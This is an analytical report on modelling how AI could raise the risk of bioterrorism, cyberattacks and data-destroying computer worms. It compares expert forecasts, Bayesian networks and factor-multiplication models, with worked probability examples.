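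The panel's other answers fit the second row quite well. The median risk was 1.3% if half the novices with AI completed the tasks, close to the 1.2% given by a straight line through the answers for 5% and 25%. That line starts at 0.2% when no novice succeeds, so on this reading about 0.2 percentage points of the 0.3% risk come from sources other than novices. That is plausible, because "human-caused" covers laboratory accidents as well as attacks by states and trained biologists. However, the individual answers behind these medians varied widely, and perhaps few people on the panel reasoned this way.

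Righetti's model gives almost the same ratio if AI doesn't affect motive. In his model, people without a biology doctorate account for about 26% of the risk before AI. If AI made them five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory and changed nothing else, the total risk would rise by a factor of 0.74 + 5 × 0.26, or about 2.0. If their attempts also doubled, as he assumes in his AI scenario, the risk would rise by a factor of about 3.3. The agreement may be partly luck, since his model leaves out states and accidents. But it means a twofold increase isn't evidence that the forecasters ignored how the factors multiply.

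The panel might also have doubted that success in a trial predicts much outside it. This can't be the whole explanation, because most panellists thought success on the core tasks correlated strongly with the ability to make an influenza virus. When the results arrived, the panel also cut its forecasts of novices' ability to make a virus much more than its forecasts of an outbreak. So whatever weakens the link between the trial and an outbreak mostly comes after the laboratory work.

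Specialists disagree about how AI affects motive. Olvera, in *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, interviewed biosecurity practitioners, who said that biological weapons are rare partly because bombs and guns serve almost any purpose better. She argues that AI doesn't yet give attackers much reason to switch to biology, because it also makes bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks easier. RAND, by contrast, lists motivational barriers among those that AI is lowering. Olvera's argument implies an *m* close to 1, while RAND's implies a higher value.

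The panel didn't expect a fivefold uplift soon. Its median prediction was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if the trial were repeated in 2026, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. The 0.7% is therefore the panel's estimate for a scenario that most of its members thought unlikely, and it has the same causal problem as the virology test. AI that could help a quarter of novices finish the tasks in 2026 would probably be surprising in other ways too.

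### Judgement compared with multiplication

A model that multiplies explicit factors includes only the dependences that its author thought of and could quantify. A forecaster can also allow for attackers who prefer other weapons, newly capable people who are less determined than existing experts, or police who respond to the first failed plot. This is an advantage because the risk depends on how people react to one another.

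It may explain why the experts in the 2025 study gave lower estimates than Righetti's formula does. If half of science graduates could make a known virus, and the other values in his AI scenario stayed the same, his formula would give a risk of about 3.6% a year. The median expert estimated 1.25% for a world in which half of non-experts could make influenza, even though the survey's question wasn't limited to lone attackers. The survey's higher death threshold explains little of the gap, since Righetti expects almost any epidemic that escalates to kill at least 100,000 people.

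The experts may have seen obstacles that the formula omits, or they may have started from 0.3% and adjusted too little, as people often do when they estimate the effect of a large change. Their overall forecasts don't show which happened. A reader who thinks an input to the formula is wrong can change it and recalculate, as with Righetti's attempt rates, but can't do this with a forecast based on intuition.

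Researchers can instead ask experts to estimate each component separately. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts give a best guess and a range for each parameter, then discuss their answers and revise them. This shows where experts disagree, but leaves the modeller with the problem of combining the factors. Asking for both the components and an overall estimate would at least show when they conflict, and the reviewers of Righetti's model did roughly this.

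Direct forecasts still raise the problem of combination if someone wants to add up forecasts of several risks. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) describes a study in which 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continue. The researchers warned against combining these percentages into a single figure, since the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. The percentages are far higher than 0.3% partly because the question covered every kind of harm from AI and a loss of $100 billion counted as a catastrophe.

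### Checking a forecast of 0.3%

People usually judge forecasters by their calibration, which means that about 10% of the events they give a 10% chance should happen. Nobody can check this directly for an epidemic with a probability of 0.3% a year. Suppose one forecaster gives a probability of 0.3% and another 1.5%. Both expect a year without an epidemic, and each such year favours the lower forecast by only about 1.2%. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 190 such years in a row to favour the lower forecast by ten to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher forecast by five to one, assuming everyone agreed that humans had caused it.

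The available evidence therefore concerns easier questions. Superforecasters earned their reputation by forecasting short-term events. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) relies on that record when it treats an earlier tournament as the best available source on future biological catastrophes. It also notes that superforecasters and experts in that tournament disagreed substantially. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, reports that the two groups nearly agreed on catastrophic risk from natural pathogens, at 1% and 0.85%, but that superforecasters generally gave lower figures for other biological risks. This may be because history offers some guide to natural pandemics and almost none to engineered ones.

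Forecasters were wrong in opposite directions on the two questions about AI and biology that have been resolved. They expected AI to take years longer than it did to match top virologists on a written test, and they expected it to help novices in the laboratory much more than it did. Neither error alone is a good reason to raise or lower their estimates of outbreak risk. Together, the errors suggest that forecasters overestimated how much an AI that scores well on a test would help a novice in the laboratory.

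AI forecasters have the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an AI model matched superforecasters on its forecasting benchmark in July 2026, but a benchmark can only score questions whose answers are known. The four models in its ensemble gave estimates from 1.5% to 7.5% for the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, while a panel of human experts had given 2%. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop summary, calls calibration against real outcomes a key unresolved challenge. It adds that human forecasts are an uncertain standard for judging AI forecasts, because groups of human experts disagree so much.

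## Bayesian networks for AI-assisted cyberattacks

A Bayesian network is a diagram that makes explicit the dependencies a forecaster would otherwise account for by intuition. Each node is a variable, and arrows run from each variable to the ones it influences. A variable's parents are the nodes with arrows into it. Each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' states.

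Researchers have applied Bayesian networks to cyberattacks more than to other kinds of AI misuse. Criminals attack computers every day, so there are at least some records of how often they try and what the damage costs.

### Three nodes

Suppose we want to know whether a criminal group will cause serious damage this year. The three nodes are whether the group is capable, whether it tries, and whether it causes the damage. An arrow runs from capability to trying, because capable groups are more likely to try, and capability and trying each have an arrow to damage. The probabilities are invented.

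| Node | State of its parents | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Capable | No parents | 20% |
| Tries | Capable | 30% |
| Tries | Not capable | 5% |
| Causes damage | Capable, tries | 40% |
| Causes damage | Not capable, tries | 2% |
| Causes damage | Capable, doesn't try | 0% |
| Causes damage | Not capable, doesn't try | 0% |

The probability of damage is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.02, or about 2.5%.

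Without the arrow from capability to trying, the network needs only one probability of trying, the overall average of 10%, and the probability of damage falls to just under 1%. The share of groups that are capable, the share that try and the chances of success are unchanged. The estimate is 2.6 times lower because removing the arrow makes motive independent of capability.

Analysts can also use a network to reason backwards from an outcome to its causes, which Jackson and colleagues call diagnostic reasoning. If the police learn that the group has attempted an attack, the probability that it is capable rises from 20% to 60%. If they learn that it has caused damage, the probability rises to 97%.

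### Why the tables grow

A yes-or-no variable with *n* yes-or-no parents needs 2ⁿ conditional probabilities, because the probability could differ for each combination of parent values. Damage has two parents, so it needs four probabilities. A variable with ten parents would need 1,024, and most of the combinations would not appear in any record.

Modellers often reduce the number with a rule called noisy-OR. They estimate, for each parent, the probability *p* that it would bring about the outcome by itself, and assume that the parents act independently. The probability of the outcome is then

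1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

where the product includes only the parents that are present. Ten parents now need ten numbers.

Suppose an AI adviser alone would give a novice a 30% chance of success, and a human mentor alone would give 20%. With both, noisy-OR gives 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 44%. The interaction contrast is 0.44 − 0.30 − 0.20 = −0.06, and for any two parents it is −p₁ × p₂. A modeller who uses noisy-OR therefore assumes in advance that the two kinds of help partly substitute for each other. If the AI's advice were useful mainly to someone with a mentor to check it, the true chance with both might be 80%, which noisy-OR couldn't produce from these two probabilities.

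When every factor is necessary, as capability, motive and opportunity are, the corresponding shortcut is to multiply. This also settles the interaction by assumption.

### Nine kinds of attack

In December 2025, the research organisation SaferAI published a general method in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and applied it to nine kinds of attack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. The method has six steps:

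1. Choose attack scenarios that represent the field.
2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, attempts per attacker per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does.
3. Estimate these four factors for a world where AI gives attackers no real help.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be at each score.
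6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation.

Multiplying the four factors gives the expected damage per year in dollars. Attempts per attacker measure motive. The number of attackers measures both motive and capability, because SaferAI defines each scenario partly by the attackers' skill. An amateur who uses AI to work at a professional level would count as another attacker in a professional scenario.

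SaferAI chose nine scenarios that were realistic, had been common in the past, and seemed likely to change with AI. Because of the last criterion, they can't be used to estimate how often AI raises cyber risk in general.

To estimate the chance that an attack succeeds, SaferAI used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that divides attacks into 14 stages. It included a stage in a scenario only if failing there would end the attack, and it treated each stage as either succeeding or failing. If attackers could complete a stage in any of several ways, SaferAI combined the probabilities with the same formula as noisy-OR.

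The baseline figures come from police, government agencies, security companies and news reports, and one expert reviewed each model. These sources often omit failed attacks, which makes the success rate look too high and the number of attempts too low. The two errors cancel if both figures come from the same record, but may not if they come from different sources, as they often must.

### Two benchmarks and fifty estimates

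SaferAI measures AI capability with two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and SaferAI ranks the tasks by how quickly the fastest human team solved them. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws that a model has to find, exploit or fix. Experts saw five tasks of increasing difficulty from each benchmark. For each task, they estimated the value of a factor, assuming attackers had an AI model that could solve that task and all the easier ones.

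The results compare the baseline with two levels of AI. "Current" AI has the best scores of late 2025, which were 55% on Cybench for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.5% on BountyBench for an OpenAI system. "Saturated" AI can solve every task.

Each factor depends on only one of the two benchmarks. The model of ransomware attacks on small firms has ten factors to estimate at five scores each, so each expert had to give 50 best guesses, with a range and a reason for each. If every factor depended on both benchmarks, there would be 25 combinations of scores, and each expert would have to give 250 estimates. The time experts need limits how much interaction the networks can include. They can represent two AI capabilities that help with different stages of an attack, because the networks multiply the estimates for the stages, but not two that help with the same stage only when combined.

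Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts SaferAI approached agreed to take part. They gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms, using a version of the Delphi method in which they revised their answers after a discussion. For the other eight, SaferAI prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. Most of the published estimates therefore come from a single AI model. SaferAI also uses that model's Cybench score to define "current" AI.

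### Human and simulated experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* also used the simulated experts to estimate the small-firm ransomware scenario and compared their estimates with the humans'. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, were often lower, by up to 70%.

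These gaps compound because the factors are multiplied together. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were each 70% lower, the total would be about 37 times lower, even if the chances of success were identical. In SaferAI's comparison, the humans' estimate of the increase in total harm was sometimes more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts may have underestimated the increase in the other eight scenarios too.

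The five AI personas' estimates also agreed with one another more than the humans' did. This is weak evidence that they were right, since personas of one AI model probably share its errors. The estimates were also sometimes inconsistent, giving a lower risk for an AI that could solve a harder task, although by definition it could also solve all the easier ones.

The human estimates also have problems. The mean of their combined distribution was above the 75th percentile, so a few very high estimates had a large effect on the mean. Experts who disagreed with the group didn't always give wider ranges. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

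### Which risks went up

The table gives the direction of change in expected harm between the baseline and current AI, using the simulated experts' estimates.

| Scenario | Attackers | Change with current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | Amateurs with up to $1,000 | Rises, most of the nine |
| Data theft and extortion | One to three people with about $10,000 | Rises, through more attacks rather than better odds |
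| Selling stolen access | One to three people with about $10,000 | Rises |
| Knocking services offline | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Rises |
| Ransomware, small firms | About ten people with about $1 million | Rises |
| Ransomware, large firms | About ten people with about $1 million | Falls |
| Sabotage, regional power company | Leading cyber institutions | Rises |
| Sabotage, major power company | Leading cyber institutions | Rises |
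| Espionage | Top unit of a leading state | Falls, in all four factors |

With saturated benchmarks, estimated harm is higher than with current AI. No consistent pattern links the increase to the attackers' skill.

The two decreases are poor evidence that AI makes anyone safer. The simulated experts suggested that current tools might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, but an expert spy unit could presumably stop using a tool that didn't help. SaferAI also found a statistical cause: some baseline estimates have a long upper tail, which raises their mean, while the simulated experts tended to give narrow, symmetric ranges. Suppose a baseline has a best guess of 10 and a mean of 20. If a simulated expert raises the best guess to 12 with a symmetric range, the mean falls from 20 to 12, a 40% decrease, even though the expert expected an increase. The same problem could also make the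 estimated increases in other scenarios too small.

SaferAI paired small and large targets to see whether AI would let attackers move up to larger ones. For ransomware, there was no clear sign of this. For power companies, the number of attackers rose more for the large target than for the small one, but the number of successful attacks rose less. Each scenario has its own network, so none can represent an attacker who gives up a small target to attack a large one, and adding the scenarios together could count that attacker twice.

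These results are all in expected dollars per year, so they don't give the probability of a catastrophe. An expected loss of $1 billion could mean a thousand attacks that cost $1 million each, or a 1% chance of one that costs $100 billion. In the scenario for the major power company, the attack cuts off about a million customers and costs billions of dollars, which may not reach even the lower of Karnofsky's two thresholds, $10 billion. SaferAI acknowledges that its method handles rare, extreme losses poorly, and advises against using its exact numbers for decisions.

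### Where the networks allow dependence

The benchmark score is a parent of many factors, so one result can change several of them at once. If AI solves harder tasks, there may be more attackers, more attempts, a higher chance of success and larger losses. Capability and motive can therefore both rise as AI improves, much as they do in Righetti's AI scenario.

The networks also allow some dependence between the stages of an attack, because experts estimate each stage on the assumption that the previous one succeeded. In the earlier example of a group that might be competent or incompetent, multiplying the average chances gave 12.5% instead of the true 36.5%. When each stage is conditional on the previous one, the chance of success rises from 0.5 at the first stage to 0.82 at each later stage, because success is good evidence that the group is competent. The estimate is then 0.5 × 0.82 × 0.82,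 or 33.6%.

SaferAI argues that conditioning on the previous stage alone loses no information, since every stage is necessary. This is true if passing one stage implies having passed all the earlier ones. Otherwise, it introduces a small error, as in this example.

The simulation draws all the factors from one expert at a time, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces consistently pessimistic totals. This makes the final distribution suitably wide.

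### Where they assume independence

The network has no arrow between the number of attempts and the chance of success. When the benchmark score is fixed, as it is for both current and saturated AI, a single expert's estimates of motive and capability vary independently.

This matters if attackers within a scenario differ. Suppose there are 10 strong groups that each make 100 attempts a year with a 10% chance of success, and 90 weak groups that each make 10 attempts with a 1% chance. Together they succeed 109 times a year. The average group makes 19 attempts with a 1.9% chance of success. Multiplying these averages by 100 groups gives only 36 successes. The calculation is correct if the success rate is averaged over attempts (5.7%) instead of over groups. An expert who pictures a typical attacker will probably give a rate closer to the average over groups.

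*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* notes that a higher chance of success might also attract more attackers, and an expert can allow for this when estimating the number of attempts. But that estimate stays the same if a user of the network later halves the chance of success to represent a new defence. The network will then misestimate the benefit of the defence if some attackers would have given up.

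*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* discusses a simpler formula used by Wisakanto and colleagues. They multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if they do. The formula has far less detail than SaferAI's networks, but its second term directly represents motive given capability.

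Opportunity hardly varies in the nine networks. SaferAI assumes that attackers have full use of the AI model, because determined people can currently get around most safeguards. It also assumes that defenders don't respond with better AI of their own. For future versions of the networks, it suggests multiplying the risk estimate by the probability that attackers get access.

### Dividing an increase among its causes

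SaferAI also estimated how much each of the four factors contributed to the change in harm, using Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's gains among its members. The resulting shares add up to 100%, unlike those in Rothman's pies, which added up to more. To calculate them, the analyst introduces the changes one at a time, records how much each adds, and averages the results over every possible order.

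In the earlier example, the chance of success rises from 1% to 5% and attempts rise from one a year to three. Expected catastrophes therefore rise by 0.14 a year, from 0.01 to 0.15.

| Order of introduction | Added by better odds | Added by more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Better odds first | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| More attempts first | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.08 | 0.06 |

The method attributes 57% of the increase to better odds of success and 43% to more attempts. It divides the interaction effect of 0.08 equally between the two factors. This equal split is a convention, because neither factor alone would have produced any of the interaction effect.

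SaferAI applies the method to the logarithm of total harm. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so each factor adds the same amount whatever the order, and the averaging changes nothing. A factor's contribution is the logarithm of the number that multiplies it. Here the shares are 59% and 41%, close to the previous ones.

The choice can matter much more. In Righetti's model, AI raises the annual probability of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.14% through greater capability and a doubling of most attempt rates. Motive's share of that increase depends on the method:

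| Method | Share due to motive |
|---|---|
| Raise motive first | 4% |
| Shapley value of the logarithm | 19% |
| Shapley value of the probability | 25% |
| Raise motive last | 46% |

The last figure is the share of the increase that would disappear if attempt rates stayed at their old level. That makes it the most useful figure to an official who wants to deter attackers, whereas the first would make deterrence look almost pointless.

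SaferAI scales its shares so that their absolute values add up to 100% even when some factors fall. If AI multiplied the four factors by 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the shares would be 50%, 25%, 0% and −25%, and total harm would quadruple. Much smaller changes in the same proportions would give identical shares but raise harm by only 15%. The shares therefore don't measure how much total harm increased.

No single factor dominated across the nine scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, which the simulated experts attributed to the risk of arrest and limits on attackers' infrastructure. But this ranking depends on estimates of quantities, where the simulated experts' answers differed most from the humans'. If the simulated experts' estimates of how many more attacks AI would bring are too low, SaferAI's analysis also understates the share due to motive.

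### Berkeley's network for phishing

In January 2026, Jackson and colleagues at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity sketched a Bayesian network for phishing. Its outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious email. The attacker's nodes include how well AI writes and how credible the message is, and the defender's include email filtering. Another node is how fast defenders adapt.

This model covers roughly one stage of SaferAI's phishing scenario in more detail. It leaves out the damage and the number of attackers, although Jackson and colleagues suggest adding the volume of phishing as a variable. Its main advantage is that it includes defences, which SaferAI leaves at their old level.

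In one study, 54% of people clicked on links in messages that AI had researched and written, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing. An AI model in the same study detected 97.25% of phishing messages without any false alarms. If detection and persuasion were independent, only about 1.5% of the AI-written messages would both get past such a filter and receive a click, much lower than the 12% for ordinary phishing without a filter. AI could therefore raise or lower the number of successful attacks, depending on how quickly defenders adopt it. Attackers could also use AI to write messages that evade filters, so a network would need an arrow from the attacker's AI to the detection rate.

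Jackson and colleagues present the network as an illustration and don't calculate a probability. They concede that no standard method exists for turning the results of AI tests into the probabilities the network needs. They also warn that security companies may exaggerate the threats their products address. One of their sources recorded about 275,000 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2020 and 1.13 million in the same quarter of 2025. The increase began before chatbots were widely available, so an analyst can't attribute all of it to AI.

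One reason to prefer Bayesian networks to other methods is that they can work with little data, because experts can fill the gaps with their own estimates. If experts supply almost all the inputs, the results are still mostly opinion, although the network makes each assumption easier to find and dispute.

### When a benchmark reaches its limit

SaferAI chose Cybench and BountyBench partly because no AI model had come close to solving all their tasks. That may not last, because GPT-6 Astra, released about a year after Claude Sonnet 4.5, got a perfect score on a public cyber benchmark. The strongest models of 2026 probably score near the maximum on Cybench too.

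If two models both solve every benchmark task, the network gives them the same estimate, even if one is far more dangerous. The experts were asked about an AI that could only just complete the benchmark, so their answer could be much too low for one that goes well beyond it. To fix this, SaferAI would have to add harder tasks and ask the experts again. Developers' cyber thresholds have the same problem if they depend on a benchmark that no longer distinguishes between models.

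The scale is uncertain even below its limit. AI models don't solve tasks in the same order as people, so "the hardest task solved" can misrepresent what a model can do. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (manipulating people rather than computers), although the scenario with the largest estimated increase depends on it.

### What real incidents can add

Cyberattacks are common enough to test some of these estimates. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If real damage barely changes, the modellers know something is wrong. Smaller effects are harder to detect because cybercrime varies so much from year to year. Chainalysis, one of SaferAI's sources, reported a fall of about 36% in ransom payments in a single year, so a 20% increase caused by AI could easily go unnoticed.

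Individual incidents are more useful for checking a network's structure. In 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI agent to extort 17 organisations in one month. The case suggests that AI can raise both an attacker's skill and the number of attacks they attempt. Jackson and colleagues propose testing whether a network would have predicted such an incident using only the information available beforehand. A fair test would also have to include periods without attacks, because otherwise a network that always predicted attacks would do well.

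An incident report shows that AI was involved, but not whether the attack would have failed without it. Companies also mostly detect misuse of their own models, so the record may miss people who run an AI model on their own computers. More incident reports would improve estimates of how often people use AI in attacks, but wouldn't measure uplift without a comparison group.

The most harmful attacks also tend to have the least evidence. Fraud and ransomware provide many cases each year, while successful sabotage of a major power company is so rare that even a large error in its estimated probability could go unnoticed for decades. If an attack has never happened, as with some kinds of AI-assisted computer worm, the modeller has no baseline rate to multiply and has to estimate the number of attempts from scratch.

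## A risk model for AI-assisted computer worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another, so its author doesn't have to break into each one. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimate how much AI could add to the risk from worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data and cause at least $1 billion in damage. They wrote the report for GovAI, which also published Righetti's bioterrorism model. The two models have a similar design, but the evidence on motive is better for worms because many people have released one.

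The model leaves out worms that change their own code after release. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) study adaptive worms in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, and Scientific American reports that researchers built a prototype AI-powered worm in an isolated virtual environment.

### What the makers of WannaCry and NotPetya wanted

Since 2009, only two data-damaging worms have cost more than $1 billion, and both appeared in 2017. They used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency had developed in secret. A group called the Shadow Brokers stole the tools and published them that April.

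North Korean hackers released WannaCry in May 2017, apparently to collect ransoms. It infected about 230,000 computers in seven hours before a researcher found a way to halt most of the damage. Halstead and Righetti put the cost at $1 billion to $4 billion. The ransom accounts received about $250,000, so victims lost at least $4,000 for every dollar the attackers were paid. The attackers presumably foresaw serious economic harm but didn't aim to cause it.

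Russia released NotPetya in June to damage Ukraine during their armed conflict. About three-quarters of the infected computers were in Ukraine, but most of the financial damage was probably elsewhere. Crosignani and colleagues found losses of $9.1 billion among eight firms outside Ukraine and the businesses that depended on them. Ukraine's finance minister put his country's loss at 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million. If both figures were right, Ukraine would have borne only about a twentieth of the cost. Halstead and Righetti consider the minister's figure unreliable. They estimate total damage at around $10 billion and think a substantial part of it may have been accidental.

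Neither government seems to have wanted a worldwide disaster. A model that counted only attackers with that aim would have missed both worms, so for this kind of harm, motive has to include a willingness to risk far more damage than intended.

### Reasons not to release a worm

The groups best able to build a worm have good reasons not to release one. Russia's NotPetya worm also hit Russian companies, and Russia has not used a worm in its conflict with Ukraine since. In 2008, a Ukrainian criminal group infected about 10 million computers with the Conficker worm, but the worm attracted so much attention that the group never used it for a major attack. Criminals who rely on a government's tolerance could lose it if their worm infects computers in that country.

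Targeted crime also pays better than spreading a worm. North Korean hackers stole $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange, without negotiating thousands of small ransoms. States can instead use their best hacking tools for espionage, which other governments tolerate more than destruction.

Individuals have been less cautious. In a dataset of 17 major worms compiled by the researcher Tom Johansmeyer, individuals probably launched eight, all between 1999 and 2004. The creator of ILOVEYOU, which corrupted documents and reached about 50 million computers, apparently wanted to prove his skill. Better security later made such attacks too difficult for most individuals. Halstead and Righetti distrust the dataset's damage figures but accept that attacks have declined.

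### Five groups and three factors

Halstead and Righetti divide possible attackers into five groups by their resources. They argue that the main obstacle to building a worm is developing an "elite exploit", code that takes control of a computer without any action by its user and works on more than 10 million machines. They estimate the chance of developing one separately from the chance of completing the rest of the work. The table gives their median estimates for a year without further progress in AI. The numbers of actors come from their survey.

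| Group | Number of actors | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the rest | At least one is willing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Teams of about ten, such as criminal gangs | 100 to 1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10 to 50 | 33% | 100% | 4% |
| Leading states such as the US, China and Russia | About 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% |

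Multiplying the two capability columns by the last column gives the probability that a group releases a worm in a given year. The noisy-OR formula used in Bayesian networks then combines the five results into the probability that at least one group releases a worm. Multiplying that probability by the damage from one worm gives the expected damage from the first attack of the year. The estimate excludes later attacks because the first could lead to better security or inspire copycats. The formula treats the groups as independent, although a leak like the one in 2017 would help several of them at once.

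Multiplying the medians in the table gives a probability of about 4.2% a year, almost all of it from states. The median of a Monte Carlo simulation will differ. The historical rate is higher, at about 13% a year (two worms between 2009 and 2025), with average damage of roughly $1 billion a year. But both worms followed the same leak, so they are closer to one event than two, and counting them as one would lower the rate to about 6% a year.

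In the willingness column, motive falls as capability rises for groups but not for the individual actors in them, because a large group is more likely to contain at least one willing member. If professionals decide independently, an 85% chance of at least one willing professional corresponds to an average of 1.9 a year, or at most 0.02% of professionals. A 3% chance among five leading states is about 0.6% for each state, at least 30 times as high. Halstead and Righetti say that, in retrospect, it might have been better to include the number of actors as a separate factor.

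### Most of the disagreement is about motive

Halstead and Righetti worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey cybersecurity experts and superforecasters in two rounds. Eight experts and 13 superforecasters took part in the first round, in July and August 2025. The second round, in December 2025 and January 2026, had only four experts and 13 superforecasters. It supplied the estimates of capability and willingness below. The last row combines each column with the same people's median capability estimates, using the same formula.

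| At least one actor willing | Authors | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | 99% | 90% | 99% |
| Individual professionals | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| Teams of about ten | 4% | 60% | 90% |
| States such as North Korea | 4% | 57% | 18% |
| Leading states | 3% | 35% | 5% |
| **Implied probability of a worm per year** | **4%** | **38%** | **26%** |

The gap between the paper's estimate and the experts' comes from motive. Replacing only the paper's estimates of willingness with the experts' would raise its result from 4% to 46%. Replacing only its estimates of capability would lower the result to about 3%.

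An annual probability of 38% implies about six worms between 2009 and 2025, but there were two. The experts may have been thinking of smaller attacks, or may expect states to become less restrained. With only four experts, one unusual answer could also have moved the median a long way. For every group, individual estimates of willingness ranged from near zero to more than 60%.

The closer agreement on capability is weaker evidence than it seems, because after the survey the authors moved several of their capability estimates towards its results, including those for teams of ten and for states such as North Korea, but did not do the same for willingness. The respondents weren't anchored in the way that the reviewers of Righetti's bioterrorism model were, since they read a 16-page version of the report without the authors' probabilities.

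### Giving the same capability to different groups

The AI scenario starts from a test result in which AI enables 25% of individual professionals to develop elite exploits with three months of full-time work. It assumes that anyone can download and run the AI model, with no safeguards. Only capability changes in the formula; willingness and damage per attack stay the same, and defenders get no benefit from AI.

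Halstead and Righetti estimate that the expected damage from the first worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The 90% intervals for expected damage span one to two orders of magnitude.

How much AI raises the risk depends largely on whether it also helps with the rest of the work. If professionals had a 25% chance of being able to develop an elite exploit, and Halstead and Righetti's other median estimates stayed the same, the annual probability of a worm would rise only from 4.2% to 5.8%. If AI also made them certain to succeed at the rest, the probability would rise to 24.6%. Halstead and Righetti think that an AI good at developing exploits would probably be good at the rest too, since both depend on general coding ability.

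The effect also depends on who gains the capability. The report doesn't test this separately, but its medians allow a simple calculation. In each row below, AI gives one group a 25% chance of being able to do the whole job, while the other groups stay as they were.

| Group that gains the capability | Willingness of that group | Probability of a worm before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual professionals | 85% (authors) | 4.2% | 24.6% |
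| Teams of about ten | 4% (authors) | 4.2% | 5.1% |
| Teams of about ten | 60% (median expert) | 5.3% | 18.5% |
| Teams of about ten | 90% (median superforecaster) | 5.8% | 25.7% |

The same increase in capability adds about 20 percentage points if it goes to professionals, but less than one point if it goes to teams as restrained as the authors believe they are. A laboratory could measure that increase precisely without knowing which row applies.

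The probability in the first row may be too low. The model assumes that everyone in a group has the same capability, so it treats 25% as the chance that all the professionals are capable. But in the test result, 25% is the share of professionals who are capable. With an average of 1.9 willing people a year, each with a one in four chance of being capable, the probability of an attack by a professional would be about 38% instead of 21%. If the people willing to attack were also the most likely to succeed, the probability could approach 85%.

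### Would AI change states' willingness?

The events of 2017 cast doubt on the assumption that willingness stays fixed. Halstead and Righetti offer two explanations for why both worms followed the leak. North Korea and Russia may have lacked elite exploits of their own, in which case the leak gave them the capability. Alternatively, the leak may have affected their motive. They may already have had exploits but kept them for espionage, and they had less reason to save the leaked ones, which would soon be useless because Microsoft had already issued a fix.

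The authors think Russia could probably develop elite exploits and North Korea was less likely to be able to. Their figures also suggest that motive changed. If states' willingness were constant and the two groups of states decided independently, the chance of both groups including a willing state in the same year would be 4% × 3%, or about 1 in 800. The chance of this happening at least once in the 26 years of Johansmeyer's data would be only 3%.

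AI that made elite exploits plentiful could have the same effect as the leak. If it doubled the willingness of both groups of states, without any change in capability, the annual probability would rise from 4.2% to 8.3%. The model gives a smaller increase when professionals gain elite exploits but no help with the rest.

For a few weeks after the leak, anyone could download an elite exploit. Far more individuals than states were probably willing to use it, but states released both of the major worms. Halstead and Righetti infer that the remaining work was too hard for individuals to finish before most computers had been updated. An AI that helped with that work would remove this protection.

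### How much damage one worm could do

The model uses the same damage estimate whoever releases the worm, even though NotPetya's makers tried to confine it to Ukraine and an individual might not try to limit the harm. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of the 2017 worms could have caused around $100 billion in damage. One simple extrapolation from WannaCry's growth reaches $3.9 trillion, but they reject figures that high because defenders would respond and because a company that has already shut down loses little more when its remaining computers are infected. If AI mainly helped people who wanted broad destruction, the average damage per worm might rise as well as the number of attacks. Less skilled attackers might make mistakes that stop a worm early or let it spread further than they intended.

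The report's simulations use a damage range of $1 billion to $150 billion, but its chapter on damage gives a lower bound of $10 billion. If damage is lognormally distributed and these ranges are 90% intervals, the median is about $12 billion with the first range and $39 billion with the second. Using the second range would roughly triple the median estimate of expected damage.

### Direct forecasts of worm attacks

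In the first survey round, experts and superforecasters also estimated the probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. If AI passed the test, the median expert's estimate rose 3.5-fold to 41%, and the median superforecaster's rose threefold to 15%. These increases imply starting estimates of about 12% and 5%.

Respondents also estimated the total damage from all data-damaging worms in a year:

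| | Without the AI | With the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median expert | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| Median superforecaster | $10 billion | $33 billion |

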